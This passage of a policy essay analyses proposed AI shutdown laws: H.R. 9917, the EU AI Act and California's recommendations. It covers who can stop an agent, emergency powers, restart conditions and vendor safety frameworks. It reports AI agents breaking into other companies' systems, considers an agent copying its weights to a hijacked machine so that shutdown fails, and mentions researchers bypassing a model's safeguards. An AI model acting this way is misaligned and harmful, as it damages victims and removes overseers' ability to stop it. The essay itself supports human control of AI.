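### Who would receive the order?

When an agent starts breaking into other companies' systems, the law is most useful if the person who has to stop the agent is able to do so.

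| The agent's model runs on | Who can stop the agent | Who must act under H.R. 9917 | Who must act under the EU's Article 26(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor's servers | The vendor, or the customer for its own harness | The vendor, if large enough | The customer, if the use is high-risk |
| A company's servers, from open weights | The company, or its cloud provider | Usually nobody | The company, if the use is high-risk |
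| An individual's laptop, from open weights | The owner | Nobody | Nobody, if the use is personal |

The proposals work best for a model that the vendor hosts. The vendor receives the order and can carry it out within minutes if it knows which accounts to close or is willing to close them all. Lieu bases his case for urgency on such models, citing hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But an order to one vendor wouldn't stop a harness that can switch to another vendor's model.

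In the second case, a freight company has downloaded an open-weight model and runs the agent on rented servers. The company could stop the agent at once, but H.R. 9917 doesn't cover the company because it doesn't sell access to the model. The bill might cover the model's developer, if the developer earns enough and a download counts as a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service, but the developer can stop only the copies it hosts. The cloud provider could switch off the servers, but renting out machines doesn't bring it under the bill. The EU's duty would fall on the freight company, which can stop the agent, but only if the company's use counts as high-risk, and planning delivery routes probably doesn't.

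The Secretary could change the definitions to cover more developers of open-weight models, since the bill directs the department to consider how companies make weights available. The change would not give those developers control over copies on other people's machines, and California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. A law that required developers to be able to shut down every copy would be impossible to obey after release, so in practice it would ban them from publishing the weights. Legislators may want such a ban, but they should debate it openly instead of hiding it in a shutdown duty.

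An individual's laptop is outside nearly all of these rules. The EU Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and H.R. 9917 covers only large companies. The owner can turn the laptop off but has no special duty to do so. If she refuses, the authorities have to rely on ordinary law, such as a court order or a warrant to seize the computer. President Trump's June executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but a prosecution comes after the break-in.

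A shutdown order may be impossible to carry out if an agent has copied its weights to a hijacked machine. The developer does not control that machine, and its owner may not know the agent is there. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone can halt it, and an emergency power over the infrastructure that agents run on. That power would let a government order the freight company's cloud provider to stop an agent, and perhaps also the provider hosting the hijacked machine. It would help much less if the agent were running on a laptop at home. Emergency orders could also go to firms that know nothing about the agent, so the government would have to tell them exactly which machine to stop.

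### The case for emergency powers

Lieu argues that the government needs a procedure before the next emergency. He says that in June it had to improvise with a trade law that defined no risk thresholds and left no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. His bill would name a responsible official, provide milder measures, require a report to Congress and allow a court to review the order. A vendor that decides on its own to shut down a model is not obliged to give the public any of these safeguards.

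Yet his bill would probably not have authorised the June withdrawal. The publicly known evidence was that researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, which is not on the bill's list of incidents. The bill also leaves the Commerce Department's trade powers in place, so a government that could not meet the bill's test might use them again. If Congress wants the new procedure to replace this improvised use of trade powers, the law has to say so.

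Emergency orders are also slower than a company's own decision to stop. An order under H.R. 9917 requires an official finding and consultation with two other officials, while OpenAI could stop its own tests without asking anyone. In July the main delay came before any decision to stop, because OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible. A government order would be most useful against a company that knows about a danger and refuses to act, which is the situation California's recommendations address. Anthropic's refusal in June, the best-known so far, is weak evidence for the power, since the company may have been right that the bypass was minor.

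Governments can be wrong, and an official might stop a model to punish a critic or help a competitor. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and an order from California against a model hosted there could cut off users far beyond the state. Court review reduces this danger but may come too late for a customer who loses a service overnight. H.R. 9917 also exempts the non-public information in companies' submissions from freedom-of-information requests. This protects trade secrets but may leave outsiders unable to judge whether an order was justified.

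DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the government would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. These companies would carry out a shutdown and hold most of the evidence for ordering one. H.R. 9917 gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. California's report recommends 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent. Shorter deadlines are better, but they would have made little difference in the July attack. OpenAI recognised its part in the attack on 20 July and disclosed it the next day, within all three limits, but the attack had ended a week before the disclosure.

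Regulators therefore need sources other than the vendor. H.R. 9917 would let officials demand documents and testimony. California's report proposes that independent auditors examine models throughout development and give the state their unredacted findings. But auditors who depend on a company for work may hesitate to offend it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that they are "under soft pressure" to keep good relations with the laboratories. The report suggests the state could assign auditors to companies, which would remove much of that pressure. Regulators should also consider evidence from victims, since Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI understood it.

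The evidence required should depend on what the order would do. Slowing one account for an hour does little harm if officials are wrong, so a credible warning could justify it. Shutting down a model that hospitals use should require much stronger evidence and a plan for the hospitals. H.R. 9917 requires a proportionate response but uses the same list of incidents for every measure, so officials could not impose even a brief slowdown on a warning alone. California's recommendations, by contrast, are too loose, because "serious risk" gives officials considerable discretion.

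### When may the system run again?

Perez notes that laws on stopping AI almost never provide for conditional restarts like that of Fable 5. If the law doesn't set a condition for restarting, a company doesn't know what it has to fix, and an official can keep a shutdown order in place to extract unrelated concessions.

California's test, whether the immediate danger has passed, is better than none. But a model is not dangerous while it is off, so officials could say the danger has passed as soon as the shutdown works. A more useful test would require the company to find the cause and show that the repair works. OpenAI had not done this when it restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. An order could also expire after a fixed period unless the government justified extending it with fresh evidence.

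### What developers have promised

Until governments pass such laws, stopping a dangerous model depends largely on its vendor's own policy. Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none commits the company to designing models that can be interrupted or provides for halting a model already in use. These frameworks mostly tie safeguards to what a model can do. Such rules can delay a release, but they don't cover what a company should do if a model that passed its tests starts causing harm while customers are using it.

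Under an internal OpenAI rule, staff should pause an activity if they cannot quickly rule out an emergency. This comes closer to a commitment to stop. Unlike most of the proposed laws, it has a trigger and a deadline, but OpenAI can withdraw it at any time.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez points out that the proposal concerns the pace of development and leaves open how to stop a system already running. Evaluators inside a company could still help, because they might see a warning that its staff had dismissed, but they could act on it only if the company or a law gave them the power to do so.
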